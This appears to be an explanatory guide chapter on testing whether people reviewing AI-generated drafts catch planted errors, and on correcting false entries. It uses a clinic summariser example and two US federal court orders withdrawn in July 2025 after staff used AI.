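Even if reviewers catch all 60 errors that a hospital plants, their miss rate could still be about 5 per cent. Reviewers who miss a share *m* of such errors have a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of catching all *n* planted ones, which is about 1 in 22 when *m* is 5 per cent and *n* is 60. The usual 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of *m* that makes this chance exactly 1 in 20. It is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

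| Errors planted | Highest plausible miss rate if reviewers catch all | Highest plausible miss rate if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 28% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

Testers need about 300 planted errors, with none missed, to show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. They need far fewer to show that review is poor. If reviewers missed two-thirds of errors, as the doctors in Biro's experiment did, they would usually miss between 33 and 47 of 60 planted errors.

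The figures apply only to the kinds of error in the test. If the 60 errors consist of 15 wrong doses, 15 wrong names, 15 omissions and 15 false diagnoses, and reviewers catch them all, their true miss rate for each kind could still be as high as 18 per cent. An individual reviewer who catches ten out of ten could likewise have a miss rate of up to 26 per cent, so a hospital shouldn't rank its staff on such small numbers.

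Planted errors also need to resemble real ones. The absurd sentences that Draft One can insert into police reports show whether an officer read the draft, but not whether the officer compared it with the recording. Testers can create better planted errors from the organisation's past mistakes. These should include omissions, which testers can imitate by deleting a symptom or an allergy from a clinical note.

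Planting errors more often finishes the test sooner but gives a less accurate picture of normal review. In the earlier hospital example, four of the better model's 400 daily drafts were wrong. Planting four more a day would double the number of errors in the queue and take 75 days to reach 300 planted errors. Planting 40 a day would take just over a week, but reviewers would encounter errors 11 times as often as usual and would probably become more alert.

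### Keeping planted errors out of real records

If reviewers miss a third of 60 planted errors, they will sign 20 false drafts. The safest method is to plant errors only in invented or past cases that staff see in their normal queue but that cannot reach a real record. However, a reviewer may recognise a fictional patient and take extra care.

Planting errors in live drafts avoids this problem but needs its own barrier to keep those errors out of the record. The software can keep a separate list of the altered drafts and refuse to release any of them, even with a signature. As soon as the reviewer signs, it reveals the planted error and asks for a signature on a clean version. At the end of each day, someone checks that the number of errors planted equals the number removed. If a planted error is unaccounted for, the hospital should treat it as a genuine false entry and start correcting it.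 The hospital should test the release block with a harmless marker before planting any errors.

A reviewer can still act on a draft that has been blocked. A doctor who reads about a false penicillin allergy may phone the pharmacy before signing. Live tests are therefore unsuitable for urgent cases or for facts that someone might act on immediately. At the reactor, planted commands should be tested only in a simulator.

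### Correcting a false entry

Some errors will get through anyway. Suppose a clinic installs an update to its AI summariser on Monday, and the new version sometimes drops the word "no", so that "no penicillin allergy" becomes "penicillin allergy". On Thursday a doctor notices one such note. The clinic can correct the fault in five steps:

1. Stop the route. The clinic withdraws the summariser's write access and holds its unsigned drafts, letters and data extracts. It keeps the faulty version and its logs for investigators.
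2. Find every affected entry. The provenance records show that the new version wrote 620 notes. Without a recorded version, the clinic would have to check every AI-written note since it last knew that the tool worked, which could be weeks earlier.
3. Mark each false entry without erasing it. The original stays in the history with the reason for its withdrawal, the time, the name of the person who withdrew it and a link to the correction. Programs that read current allergies must no longer find it.
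4. Notify everyone who relied on the entry. The clinic uses its access logs and sent messages to identify them, tells them what was wrong, and asks them to confirm that they have corrected their copies.
5. Recheck what people or programs derived from it. A doctor may have chosen a less suitable antibiotic because of the false allergy, and correcting the record doesn't change the prescription.

Erasing the entry would be simpler, but an investigator asking why a doctor avoided penicillin on Tuesday needs to see what the record contained that day. Correcting only the clinic's record would leave other copies in use, such as the one the screening service probably held in the Annie case.

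Checking 620 notes at three minutes each would take 31 hours. The clinic could start with the 90 that mention an allergy and then sample the remaining 530 for other lost negatives. The sample has to be large, because if staff checked 60 of the 530 and found nothing wrong, about 25 of the rest could still be faulty.

The first step needs care when it affects equipment. Switching off the reactor's temperature model must not disable the emergency cooling, and the plant should decide in advance which controls take over. The last step may also require a physical inspection, because a vessel that overheated may still be damaged after the temperature log is corrected.

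Once the clinic has corrected the notes, it can use the original letter to test every later version of the summariser. Song recommends adding each past failure to a permanent set of tests and never removing one just to let a new release pass. Experts can retire a test if the requirements change.

### Two court orders withdrawn in July 2025

Two American federal judges had to correct court orders that their staff had used AI to prepare. In letters answering questions from Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, both judges explained that their chambers had placed an early draft on the docket, the official list of filings in a case, before it had gone through normal review.

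New Jersey judge Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities case involving CorMedix. The intern had no permission and told no one, and both the judge's chambers and the law school prohibited such use. Mississippi judge Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. According to the Clarke County Tribune, that order temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes.

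| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Draft on the docket | 30 June to 23 July | 20 to 23 July |
| Who reported the errors | Defendants' lawyers | Defendants' lawyers |
| Replacement | A later opinion, with a footnote about the withdrawn draft | A corrected order on 23 July |
| Original | Removed from public view; clerk's office keeps a copy | Removed from public view; clerk's office keeps a copy, and another is attached to a later motion |
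| New checks | Written ban on generative AI for research and drafting; stronger review at several levels | Independent review by a second law clerk; printed copies of all cited cases |

The errors went beyond faulty citations. The Senate Judiciary Committee stated that Wingate's order named parties who were not in the case, referred to four people who did not appear in it, and misquoted state law. Neals's opinion attributed inaccurate quotations to the defendants. Checking each ruling against its case file would have exposed the false parties and quotations.

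Both judges marked the withdrawal on the docket but hid the original order. Both said they did this because people, including those without lawyers, might otherwise cite a flawed order. In a footnote to his later opinion, Neals acknowledges that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but he doesn't mention AI there. A reader would need his letter to learn how the errors arose.

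Wingate's replacement was more contentious. The committee accused him of backdating it and of dismissing the mistakes as "clerical". Wingate replied that the docket recorded the replacement on 23 July, and that "clerical" meant a failure to confirm facts, not a fault in the core legal reasoning. Both accounts of the dates could be accurate, since a replacement can carry the original date while the docket shows when it was filed. Grassley asked Wingate to put the original back on the docket to keep the history transparent, but Wingate declined.

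The judges' concern about misuse is reasonable, but a court could address it by leaving the original order available with "withdrawn, do not cite" on every page and a link to the replacement. Anyone who had relied on the first version could then see what had changed. This matters especially for Neals's opinion, which was public for more than three weeks. Neither letter describes a search for people who had cited or relied on the withdrawn orders.

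The new checks also don't stop someone from docketing an unreviewed draft, which was part of the original problem. Both chambers already required several levels of review, including citation-checking software, and the drafts skipped that review. Adding another reviewer helps only with drafts that go through the process. Wingate's printed cases could help if the person who dockets an order refuses any draft without them. A stronger barrier would be a filing system that accepts an order only with a record that the judge approved that exact version. The court could test it by trying to file a harmless dummy order without that record.

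Neals's ban is also weak because the intern had already broken an unwritten version of it, and putting the rule in writing makes it clearer but does not enforce it. Some judges and law professors also objected that courts would gain more by embracing AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). A block on unreviewed orders would be useful whether courts ban AI or embrace it, since it would also stop drafts with human errors.

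### Guidance for the federal courts

On 31 July 2025, eight days after both withdrawals, the federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff. It did not publish the guidance, but the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) described it in its own letter to Grassley. The judiciary advises users to review and independently verify all AI output, and reminds them that they remain accountable for the work. It cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and urges extreme caution with novel legal questions. It also advises users to consider whether to disclose their AI use, and courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

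Independent verification is the right standard, and it would probably have caught the errors in both drafts. But the Administrative Office describes the guidance as general, non-technical suggestions, and its summary mentions no mechanism to keep an unverified draft off the docket. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Grassley called for more decisive and permanent policies.

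The US federal judiciary was still preparing permanent AI policies in September 2026. Its AI task force had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, and it expected to present more within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy on using AI, according to Judge Xavier Rodriguez in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). A district can therefore act to block unreviewed orders without waiting for the task force.
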